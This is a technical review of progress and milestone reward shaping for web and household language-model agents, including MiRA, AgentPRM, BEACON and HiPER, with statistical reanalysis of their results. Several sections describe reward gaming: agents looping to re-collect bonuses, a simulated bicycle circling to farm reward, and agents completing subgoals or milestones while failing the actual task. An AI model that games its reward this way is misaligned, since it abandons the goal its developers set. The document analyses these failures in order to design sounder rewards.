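A predictor can also work without subgoals. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate the agent's chance of success after a given action. They call this chance the action's "promise" and the change from the previous action its "progress". *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a different method, also called AgentPRM.

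The loss covers both quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big].$$

Here M_t is the model's estimate after action t, Q̂_t is the training label, and β, set to 1, weights the error in the change. The second term matters only when estimates of the chance are imperfect. Suppose a step should raise the score by 0.083, but the model's estimate is 0.05 too high before the step and 0.05 too low after it. Both errors are small, but the predicted change is −0.017, so a useful step looks harmful. MiRA also rewards the agent for changes in the score, but its loss has no term for errors in those changes.

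To produce the labels, Xi and colleagues sample 16 attempts per task and combine the result of each with the model's own current estimates. Without discounting, the label for step t of an attempt that ends at step T is

$$\hat Q_t=\lambda^{T-t}y+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\lambda^{k-t}M_k,$$

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ is 0.95. The result makes up 95% of the label one step before the end and about 60% ten steps before it. The model's estimates fill in the rest, which makes the labels less dependent on the luck of a single attempt.

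Restarting from every step to count successes used 1.9 times as many tokens as this method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world. The labels from this method also gave slightly better results.

Xi and colleagues mainly used the model to choose between possible actions while the agent was running. In their largest search on 100 WebShop tasks, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reached 76.0% with their model and 54.5% with one trained to predict the attempt's final result from every step, which is also how MiRA trains its value critic. On BabyAI the results were close, at 89.8 and 89.1. Removing the loss term for changes lowered performance. In a smaller test, they used the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent improved more steadily than with the alternatives.

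In the help-page example, this target correctly assigns no progress to opening the page, because doing so does not change the chance of success. It also uses failed attempts without needing anyone to judge how far they got.

However, a single success does not show which of its steps mattered. The model has to learn this by comparing many attempts, while MiRA's subgoal marks give some indication from one attempt. The chance of success also depends on the agent. If a weak agent almost always fails after creating a GitLab project, its estimated chance of success will barely rise when it creates one, even though the task requires it. A subgoal list would still give credit for the project. Xi and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on judged subgoals, so it is unclear which target would train a better web agent.

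## Adding predicted progress to the reward

MiRA adds the change in predicted progress to the agent's reward at every step. A fixed bonus for each subgoal or useful-looking step would be simpler, but an agent may be able to collect it repeatedly.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose a developer gives the agent 0.1 each time it opens the form for a new GitLab project, which takes one click. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that completes the task with its eleventh action earns about 0.35 for success and at most 0.1 for opening the form once. An agent that keeps opening the form and going back collects the bonus every second step. Its total approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.53, so it earns more than the agent that completes the task.

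Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

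Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a version small enough to work by hand. A bicycle stands on a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 for every move between positions towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can earn any amount by going back and forth. If the developer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the round trip earns −2, as it did before the bonus.

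Another solution is to give each bonus only once. This stops the loop, but the agent still keeps the bonus when its attempt fails, so it may learn to complete the easy subgoals quickly and neglect the rest.

### A form of extra reward that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised the idea of subtracting for moves back. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, starts with a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

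$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

They proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any choice of Φ, even a poor one. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling it may make a worse policy optimal.

The main result follows from a cancellation. Suppose an attempt of T actions passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

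$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s_0) remains. That number is fixed before the agent acts, so the extra reward changes the total of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

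For example, an attempt might pass through states with potentials 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and then end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra rewards are 0.25, 0.13 and −0.70, and their discounted total is 0.25 + 0.117 − 0.567 = −0.2. An attempt that goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and then ends also has a discounted total of 0.07 − 0.27 = −0.2.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state and the task, not on the action the agent is about to take.
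- The extra reward uses the same discount factor as the agent's objective.
- Every attempt ends with the same potential, normally 0. Otherwise the agent keeps γ^T Φ(s_T), which is a bonus for stopping in a state that looks nearly finished.
- If there is no discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state where the agent can earn nothing more.

MiRA's predictor can meet the first condition because the agent's whole history can serve as the state. The predictor changes during training, but the terms still cancel if a single version scores the whole attempt.

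### Why use a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged?

Potential-based shaping can change how quickly an agent learns. Many reinforcement learning methods store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as starting with Q-values based on the potential, so a good potential helps in the same way as good initial estimates.

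This also means shaping can preserve the best policy and still be of little use. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit depends on the initial Q-values and the rewards from the environment.

The ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would earn from each state. Klassen notes that with this potential, the optimal value of every state becomes zero, which makes learning easy. Nobody knows these totals in advance, so developers have to approximate them.

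Completed subgoals provide one approximation. In an example from Ng and colleagues, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and each step costs 1. With n subgoals completed and an estimated t steps for the task, the potential is

$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t.$$

If t is 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −12 after three flags, so each flag raises it by 8. The 0.5 reflects an assumption that the agent is halfway to its next subgoal. MiRA's progress scores also give every subgoal the same value.

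### MiRA's reward leaves out a discount

MiRA's reward at step t is

$$r'_t=r_t+\alpha\big[P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)\big],$$

where r_t is the reward for final success, P is the predicted progress and α is the shaping weight. Unlike the classical rule, it does not multiply the next state's progress by γ.

The table compares the two rules for an agent whose predicted progress is 0.50. It gives discounted totals over two steps with γ = 0.9, before multiplying by the shaping weight.

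| | MiRA's rule | Classical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rises to 0.75 and falls back to 0.50 | 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.175 − 0.9 × 0.30 = −0.095 |
| Progress stays at 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.095 |

Under the classical rule, going round in a loop is worth as much as standing still. MiRA's rule makes the loop worth slightly more, because the loss comes one step after the gain and is therefore discounted more.

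The incentive is weak. With a shaping weight of 0.3, each loop earns 0.0075, and an agent that looped forever would earn about 0.04 in total. MiRA's rule also limits the total from any behaviour. Adding up the discounted changes in progress gives

$$\gamma^{T-1}P(s_T)-P(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}P(s_t).$$

This is largest when every score after the first is 1, and it then equals 1 − P(s_0). The progress reward for a whole attempt therefore cannot exceed the shaping weight, however often the agent repeats itself. The total reward from a fixed bonus is limited only by discounting and the maximum number of steps.

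A larger problem is that the agent keeps its progress reward after a failure. Suppose an agent raises its predicted progress to 0.75 in three equal steps and then exits with a wrong answer. With a weight of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9, it earns 0.3 × 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.20. Another agent makes steady progress and succeeds with its 25th action. After discounting, it earns 0.08 for success and 0.11 for progress, which is slightly less in total than the agent that failed. Under the classical rule, with a potential of 0 at the start and the end, the progress rewards would cancel and the successful agent would earn more.

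Leaving out the discount has a practical advantage. If an agent takes 20 steps and gains 0.05 of progress at each, the classical rule with a discount of 0.9 gives a step that starts at progress P a reward of 0.9(P + 0.05) − P, or 0.045 − 0.1P. This is negative once P exceeds 0.45, so ten of the 20 useful steps receive a penalty. In the classical theory, the agent's estimates of future reward offset these penalties, but MiRA's value critic does not include progress in its estimates. MiRA's rule gives all 20 steps the same positive reward.

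### Combining progress with the chance of success

MiRA uses its value critic to estimate whether an action led to a better result than expected. Wang and colleagues train this critic only on the outcome judge's verdicts. Every step gets the label 1 if the judge passed the attempt and 0 if it did not, and the critic learns to predict the chance of success, V(s).

The *actor target* is the number that determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. It combines two estimates:

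$$A_t=\lambda\big[r'_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]+(1-\lambda)\big[G_t-V(s_t)\big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{u=t}^{T}\gamma^{u-t}r'_u.$$

The first bracket covers one step ahead and relies on the critic's estimate of the new state's value. The second uses G_t, the rewards the agent actually collected in the rest of the attempt. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

In an appendix to the November version, Wang and colleagues separate the same target into an outcome part and a progress part. If d_t is the change in predicted progress at step t, their result simplifies to

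$$A_t=A_t^{\text{out}}+\alpha\Big[d_t+(1-\lambda)\big(\gamma d_{t+1}+\gamma^2 d_{t+2}+\dots\big)\Big],$$

where A_t^out is the target the agent would have without any progress reward.

Suppose λ = 0.5, α = 0.3 and three attempts each have three steps left. The critic gives a 40% chance of success, and predicted progress is 0.50.

- In the first attempt, the action raises the chance to 45%. Progress then goes to 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, and the agent succeeds.
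- In the second, the action has the same immediate effect, but progress stops at 0.70 and the agent fails.
- In the third, the action lowers the chance to 35%, progress stays at 0.50, and the agent fails.

| | Outcome part | Progress part | Actor target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful action in a success | 0.208 | 0.081 | 0.289 |
| Useful action in a failure | −0.198 | 0.044 | −0.154 |
| Useless action in a failure | −0.243 | 0 | −0.243 |

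The useful action in the failed attempt still gets a negative target, so training makes it less likely. The progress reward reduces the penalty and roughly doubles the gap between the useful and the useless action in failed attempts, from 0.045 to 0.089. MiRA therefore gives partial credit for a failed attempt without treating it as a success.

The training procedure then adjusts the agent until

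$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

is as close as possible to the target. Here π_ref is an earlier version of the agent, kept as a reference, and β controls how far the new agent may move away from it. If β were 1, a target of 0.289 would make an action about 1.34 times as likely as under the reference, and a target of −0.243 would make it about 0.78 times as likely.

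Wang and colleagues also tried an update that weights each recorded action by the exponential of its target. This weight is always positive, so the update cannot directly make a bad action less likely. That version reached a success rate of about 33% after six phases of training, compared with 43% for the full method.

Using the rewards from the rest of the attempt mattered most early in training. When Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, which removes the second bracket, success fell from about 31% to about 25% in the first phases and then recovered to about 37%. They attribute the fall to errors in the value critic's early predictions, which go directly into the target.

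The formulas also contain a mismatch that may affect how much the progress reward helps. The critic predicts the plain chance of success, but G_t discounts success by how far away it is. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of success and succeeds on its eleventh action. At the first action, the discounted reward for success is 0.35, below the critic's 0.50, so without the progress reward the second bracket is negative even though the agent succeeded. If the first action raises the chance to 55% and progress is steady, the outcome part of the target is −0.08 and the progress part is 0.11, so the progress reward turns the target from negative to positive.

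Some of MiRA's benefit could therefore come from offsetting this mismatch rather than from identifying useful steps. A comparison with a critic that predicts discounted success would help separate the two effects.

### One critic or two

A developer could also train a single critic to predict the total of both rewards. But under the classical rule, a perfect critic of this kind would remove the effect of the progress reward. It would learn the value V(s) − αP(s), since the shaping terms add −αP(s) to the total from any state. The one-step estimate then becomes

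$$r_t+\alpha\big[\gamma P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)\big]+\gamma\big[V(s_{t+1})-\alpha P(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[V(s_t)-\alpha P(s_t)\big],$$

and every term that contains P cancels. The agent would get the same target as without shaping, so progress would affect its training only while the critic was still inaccurate. MiRA's separate critic prevents this cancellation, which allows the progress reward to keep influencing the agent throughout training. That influence helps when the predictor is right and does harm when it is wrong.

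Wang and colleagues compared the two designs in the November version. They also measured how well each value critic predicted final success.

| | Critic's AUROC for final success | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No progress reward | 0.78 | 30.9% |
| One critic for both rewards | 0.70 | 32.8% |
| Separate critics (MiRA) | 0.81 | 36.4% |

The single critic was worst at predicting success, as expected of a model trained to predict a mixture of success and progress. The agent trained with it did only slightly better than the one without progress reward, which fits the cancellation argument. But the differences are small. If each agent attempted all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, the two designs differed by about six tasks.

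### Choosing the shaping weight

With a shaping weight of 0.3, raising predicted progress from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 to the total reward before discounting, while success adds 1. Discounting narrows this gap considerably because the agent receives progress rewards throughout the attempt but the success reward only at the end.

The next table shows this for five weights. The second column gives the discounted progress reward in an 11-step success with steady progress, where success itself is worth 0.35. The third gives the shortest length, in steps, at which a steady success earns less than the quick failure described earlier, which reaches progress of 0.75 in three steps. The last column gives the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured.

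| Shaping weight | Progress reward in an 11-step success | Quick failure earns more than a success of | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 33 steps or more | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 25 steps or more | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 21 steps or more | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 19 steps or more | 25.5% |

At a weight of 0.8, the agent earns more for progress than for success even in a typical 11-step attempt. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the low success rates at high weights to the agent learning to complete subgoals at the expense of the task. They do not report how many subgoals these agents completed, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

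The measurements are stronger evidence for using a moderate weight instead of a high one than for adding progress reward at all. If each figure comes from one run on 165 tasks, the agents solved 60 tasks at a weight of 0.3, 51 at 0 and 42 at 0.8. In a rough test that treats the runs as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 60 to 51 about 29% of the time, and one as large as 60 to 42 about 3% of the time. The best weight could be between the tested values, such as 0.2 or 0.4.

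These figures come from a separate sensitivity study, so they can't be compared with MiRA's main result of 43.0%. Without progress reward, the agent in this study scored 30.9%, the same as the model trained only on demonstrations.

The researchers say they chose the weight on a held-out set of WebArena-Lite tasks, but they report their main results on the full set of 165, so the two sets appear to overlap. The overlap may be complete, because the five success rates correspond to 51, 52, 60, 47 and 42 successes out of 165, and no smaller number of attempts gives all five percentages. Several runs on a smaller set, such as three runs on 55 tasks, could also produce these rates.

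Choosing the best of five weights on the test tasks would make MiRA's main result somewhat better than it would be on new tasks. Developers using this method should choose the weight on separate tasks. The best weight will probably differ between projects because it depends on the discount factor, task length and the predictor's accuracy.

### What changed between the two versions of the paper

In March, Wang and colleagues wrote that the progress reward improves credit assignment "without biasing the agent" against the real goal. They said the value critic ensures this because it learns only from final success. They also proved the classical theorem for tasks with a stated goal in an appendix.

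The argument about the value critic fails because the critic supplies a baseline, while the agent learns from the actor target, which includes progress directly. The theorem does not apply either, because MiRA's reward leaves out the discount. The March paper was inconsistent on this point. In its background section, Wang and colleagues said that their method, like many practical ones, gives up the guarantee to make learning easier.

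In November, Wang and colleagues withdrew the claim. They state that the classical guarantee does not cover MiRA because the discount is missing and the critic is trained only on outcomes. They write that "auxiliary shaping can influence the learned policy", and add to the appendix that its proof does not apply to their reward or actor target. They also no longer call the target "doubly-robust", a statistical term for an estimate that stays valid if one of its two components is wrong. They now describe it as a substitute that they justify by experiment.

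The revision corrected the claims about the method but left the formulas for the reward and the actor target unchanged, along with the success rates for the five weights. The March paper therefore already showed success falling at high weights, which is evidence that progress reward can pull the agent away from the task.

A developer who wants the guarantee could use the classical rule and set the predicted progress to 0 at the end of every attempt. Wang and colleagues do not report testing this version. It might help less than MiRA's reward, because an accurate critic trained on the combined reward would cancel the effect of progress. The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and an agent that still fails more than half of its tasks is far from that policy. A biased reward that speeds up learning may help such an agent more than an unbiased one that does not.

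### Fading out the progress reward

In both versions of the paper, Wang and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the progress reward during training, but they did not test this. The idea is that partial credit helps most while the agent rarely succeeds, and that once it succeeds more often, it can learn from the reward for final success instead.

MiRA trains in six phases, so a simple schedule would lower the shaping weight from 0.30 to 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 and finally 0. For the useful action in the failed attempt above, the progress part of the target would shrink from 0.044 in the first phase to 0.017 in the fourth and 0 in the last. The developer could reuse old attempts, because MiRA calculates the progress rewards each time it updates the agent.

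Fading out the progress reward would remove the direct incentive to make progress without succeeding, but it might not remove habits the agent has already learned. MiRA makes only one pass over the data in each phase, and the update limits how far the agent can move from its reference version, so one phase without the progress reward may be too short to correct a habit formed over five phases.

A fixed schedule also fits poorly with MiRA's choice of tasks. After each phase, the method selects new tasks similar to those the agent has just failed. The agent may rarely succeed at these tasks, so it could need partial credit as much in the last phase as in the first. One alternative is to set the weight separately for each kind of task and lower it as the agent's success rate on that kind rises. An agent that reliably creates GitLab projects would then learn from final success alone on those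 tasks, while still receiving progress reward on map searches it usually fails.

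## Checking whether the added reward improved the agent

Wang and colleagues tested MiRA by training Gemma3-12B in six phases. For comparison, they trained a second agent from the same starting model over the same six phases with WebRL, the earlier method for web agents. The table gives success rates on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Agent | Success rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
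| Gemma3-12B, no training on these websites | 6.4% | – |
| After training on demonstrations | 30.9% | 24.5 points |
| After demonstrations and WebRL | 35.1% | 4.2 points |
| After demonstrations and MiRA | 43.0% | 7.9 points |

The paper's abstract highlights the rise from 6.4% to 43.0%. Two thirds of that rise came from the demonstrations, before the agent received any progress reward. Progress reward can account for at most the last 7.9 points, about a fifth of the total.

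Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison with an ablation, training MiRA without the progress predictor and keeping everything else the same. The success rate levelled off at about 35%, averaged over three runs, which is almost the same as WebRL's. Adding the predictor therefore raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

The extra reward also seems to have widened the range of tasks the agent could solve. The researchers measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate is

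$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A task solved in two of eight attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 79%. If progress reward had only made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve, the advantage should shrink as k grows. After the sixth phase, MiRA still led the version without subgoals by 7.5 points at pass@8.

### What the sample sizes allow

Wang and colleagues compared MiRA with WebRL in three settings. The ranges below for Gemma are calculated from one trained agent per method, with the tasks treated as a random sample. The range for Llama is calculated from the paper's standard errors between runs, which are 1.2 points for MiRA and 1.1 for WebRL.

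| Setting | MiRA | WebRL | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, 165 tasks | 43.0% | 35.1% | 7.9 points | −2.6 to 18.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, 812 tasks | 30.4% | 24.0% | 6.4 points | 2.1 to 10.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, 165 tasks | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4 points | −0.8 to 5.6 |

The 165 tasks alone are too few to establish that MiRA is better than WebRL. MiRA solved 71 of them and WebRL 58, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 14% of the time by chance. A paired comparison could be more precise because both agents attempted the same tasks, but it requires knowing how many tasks each agent solved that the other did not, which the paper does not report. If MiRA solved 23 such tasks and WebRL 10, the probability would fall to about 4%, but with 38 and 25 it would be about 13%.

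The full WebArena benchmark provides better evidence, since a gap of 52 tasks out of 812 is unlikely to be luck. But it uses the same kinds of websites, and Wang and colleagues say the result does not show transfer to other environments.

Testing on few tasks leaves it uncertain whether a particular agent would do better on new tasks, while having few training runs leaves it uncertain whether training again would produce an equally good agent. The paper doesn't report how much Gemma's results vary between training runs. If they vary about as much as Llama's, the 8-point gap in the ablation is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

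The result for Llama is weaker. The WebRL agent in this comparison is the model its developers released. They reported 42.4% for it in their own set-up, which is higher than MiRA's 41.2%. Wang and colleagues evaluated the same model three times and got 37.6%, 38.8% and 40.0%. But the original WebRL result used a larger training budget, so the comparison may understate MiRA's advantage.

They also report that the success rate shifts by 1 to 2 points when the outcome judge labels the results again. This suggests that the scores came partly from the judge, not only from the benchmark's checking rules. Because that judge also supplied the training reward, scores from the rules alone would be more convincing.

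### Results by website

Wang and colleagues listed the number of tasks per website in March, so readers can convert the Gemma agents' percentages into numbers of tasks solved.

| Website | Tasks | Demonstrations only | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 19 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GitLab | 30 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Shop administration | 35 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| Map | 26 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Shop | 45 | 8 | 9 | 13 |

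MiRA's advantage over WebRL comes from GitLab and the two shop sites. The researchers attribute the strong results on GitLab and shop administration to the strict order in which steps must be done there. That is plausible, but a difference of four or five tasks on one site is too small to test it. MiRA did no better than WebRL on the map site. The pool of training tasks contained few map tasks, so the researchers had to create more by altering failed ones.

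The task counts for the five sites add up to 155, not 165. MiRA's 71 successes are 43.0% of 165, so either it failed all ten remaining tasks or the researchers left those tasks out of the count. Every percentage for MiRA corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would rarely happen if the percentages were averages over several runs. The table therefore probably describes a single run, although the paper's training curves average five runs.

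### A small gain from true milestones

The phone app in *PROGRM* records real milestones, so the experiment can measure how well progress reward works when its labels are correct. All the agents below started from the same demonstrations and attempted the same 150 test tasks, so each task counts for 0.67 percentage points.

| Training after demonstrations | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
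| None | 84 | 56.0% |
| Outcome judge | 88 | 58.7% |
| Progress predictor, labels from shared actions | 89 | 59.3% |
| Progress predictor, true milestones | 93 | 62.0% |
| True milestones, about 50% more training | 101 | 67.3% |
| True milestones, reward for progress over three steps | 81 | 54.0% |

The agent trained with the method's own labels completed one more task than the agent trained with the outcome judge, which is no evidence of a benefit. The agent trained with true milestones completed five more than the outcome-judge agent, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Reliably detecting a real difference of 3.3 points would take roughly 3,400 tasks per agent. Training longer and changing how many steps the reward covers each changed the result more than the choice between these reward models did.

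The comparison also changes both how often the agent is rewarded and how accurate the rewards are. The progress predictors were better than the outcome judge at recognising failed attempts, as the earlier counts of false positives showed. An agent trained with them might improve because it received fewer undeserved rewards, even if rewarding every step contributed nothing.

### BEACON: milestones detected by rules

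Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains with a method called BEACON. Their team, at Zhejiang University and Baidu, is different from MiRA's. They presented the work, *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, at the machine-learning conference ICML.

BEACON detects completed subgoals from the environment's output instead of using a language-model judge. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands, a program checks for messages confirming that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it checks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, reports completed subgoals directly.

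The method divides each attempt at its milestones. If the agent reaches milestone k at step t_k, an action at an earlier step t in that segment receives the reward

$$r_t=R\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t},$$

where R is the reward for a milestone and γ is 0.95. Actions after the last milestone receive nothing. The method then compares each action with other attempts at the same task:

$$A_t=A^{\text{run}}+\lambda\left(r_t-b_k\right).$$

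The first term compares the final result with those of the other attempts, as GRPO does. In the second term, b_k is the average reward per step in segment k across the attempts that reached milestone k, and λ is 1.

Suppose R is 1 and two attempts reach the first milestone, one in five steps and the other in ten. Their average rewards per step are 0.90 and 0.80, so b_1 is 0.85. The last action before the milestone gets 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 in both attempts. The first action gets −0.04 in the fast attempt and −0.22 in the slow one, so the method favours reaching milestones quickly. If every attempt at the task fails, the first term is 0, but the second term still separates better actions from worse ones.

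The next table gives success rates for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing actions taken from the same situation in different attempts.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 72.8% | 21.1% | 56.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 86.1% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON | 91.4% | 45.3% | 75.6% |
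| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.8% | 53.4% | 72.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, BEACON | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |

The gains over GRPO are large, but each BEACON result comes from one training run evaluated on 128 samples. On ALFWorld, BEACON's 5.3-point lead over GiGPO with the smaller model could be due to chance. The paper's most prominent result, a rise from 53.5% to 92.9% on long ALFWorld tasks, comes from even fewer samples. Those percentages are the same as those for one type of task, fetching two objects, and 92.9% would fit 13 successes out of 14 or 26 out of 28.

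BEACON also receives information that GRPO and GiGPO do not, because its programs encode which events count as progress. A test with altered milestones on the smaller model shows that this information matters.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| All milestones | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones removed | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Five random steps used as milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
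| No milestones (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Milestones without comparing final results | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Random milestones gave almost no gain, so rewarding segments of an attempt helps only if the milestones mark real progress. With half of the real milestones removed, as if a judge had missed those completions, the method kept about half of its gain on ALFWorld and about 60% on WebShop. The study did not test the effect of marking unfinished subgoals as complete, which could do more harm.

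The last row shows why final success must remain part of the reward. On ALFWorld, an agent trained only on milestones learned to reach them but then failed the task. On WebShop, the milestones corresponded more closely to success, so performance dropped less.

### Dense credit without a judge or fixed milestones

Two other methods from 2026 use only the final result as reward and let the agent choose its own subgoals. In one of them, *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes at every step whether to keep its current subgoal, what the subgoal is, and an action. A critic estimates the agent's chance of success when the agent picks a new subgoal and while it works on one. If the estimate rises from 0.40 when the agent chooses a subgoal to 0.60 when it chooses the next, the first choice gets credit of about 0.20, ignoring discounting. The critic also assigns credit to individual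 actions and to the decision to switch subgoals.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HiPER solved 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.4% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three runs. These results are close to BEACON's, though HiPER used no outside information about milestones. But a comparison on ALFWorld showed that part of the gain came from the prompt alone.

| Training method | Usual prompt | Prompt asking for explicit subgoals |
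|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method with a critic | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

HiPER beat ordinary PPO by 27.1 points, but 13.1 of those points came from the prompt. Without a control for the prompt, the researchers might have attributed the whole gain to their credit-assignment method.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that HiPER's agents dropped a subgoal after one step on more than half of all turns, which means that many subgoals guided only one action. Their method, STAC, adds a small penalty for changing a subgoal too soon or keeping it too long. With Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, STAC raised success on ALFWorld from 83.3% to 91.4%. The 95% range for that gain was 0.2 to 16.0 points, based on three runs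 per method, and the researchers say that tests on three runs have little statistical power.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, Peng and colleagues measured 85.4%, while Wang, Yan and colleagues reported 77.6%. That 7.8-point gap is about as large as MiRA's advantage over WebRL.

### What the MiRA experiment leaves open

MiRA's ablation shows that adding the predictor helped. It does not show that the subgoal judge's marks were responsible, because removing the predictor also removes several other things:

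- **A reward for moving forward.** Progress scores rise throughout every successful attempt, so a predictor could encourage the agent to follow successful routes even if its labels said nothing about subgoals.
- **Knowledge from other agents.** The predictor first learned from the successes of two other agents. The version without it lacked this source of guidance.
- **A correction to the actor target.** As explained earlier, the progress reward partly offsets a mismatch between the value critic and the discounted reward for success.

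Wang and colleagues do not report the most informative comparison, which would train the predictor on the same successful attempts but label each step with the number of steps elapsed divided by the attempt's length. These labels can be computed without a judge. If this version also reached 43%, the judge would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 35%, the judge's marks would explain the improvement. The paper also reports no runs with other cheaper labels.

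One full MiRA training run takes about 580 GPU-hours, and the whole project used about 6,000. Five runs with elapsed-step labels would have added about 2,900. A careful test would include the following controls:

| Control | What it tests | Done in |
|---|---|---|
| No progress reward, all else equal | Whether progress reward helps at all | MiRA |
| Elapsed-step labels | Whether the judge's marks help | None of these studies |
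| Random milestones | Whether the positions of the milestones matter | BEACON |
| True milestones | How much a better judge could add | *PROGRM* |
| Reward for changes in the predicted chance of success | Whether subgoals add anything to a value critic | None of these studies |
| The same extra attempts used to train the value critic | Whether the gain comes from more data | None of these studies |
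| The same prompt for every method | Whether asking for subgoals is enough | HiPER |

Each version needs several training runs, and the researchers should report the spread between them. Settings other than the shaping weight also affect the result. Wang and colleagues found that success rose from 29.1% to 36.4% when they kept only old attempts that were moderately predictable for the current agent. A competing method therefore needs the same amount of tuning for a fair comparison.

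### When the agent never reaches the first subgoal

Progress reward helps most when an agent often gets partway through a task. The table compares two invented tasks, each with four subgoals and eight attempts.

| | Hard throughout | Hard at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the first subgoal | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of completing each later one after the previous | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.8% | 0.7% |
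| At least one success in eight attempts | 6% | 6% |
| At least one first subgoal in eight attempts | 94% | 8% |

Both tasks look equally hopeless when judged only by final success. Rewarding subgoals almost always gives the agent something to learn from on the first task, but rarely on the second. This is the *cold-start problem*, mentioned earlier as a limit of MiRA.

MiRA's formula reduces the problem slightly, because scores start to rise before the first subgoal is complete. A predictor that has learned from successes on similar tasks could reward steps towards that subgoal. But if no agent has solved a similar task, the predictor has no successful attempts to learn from.

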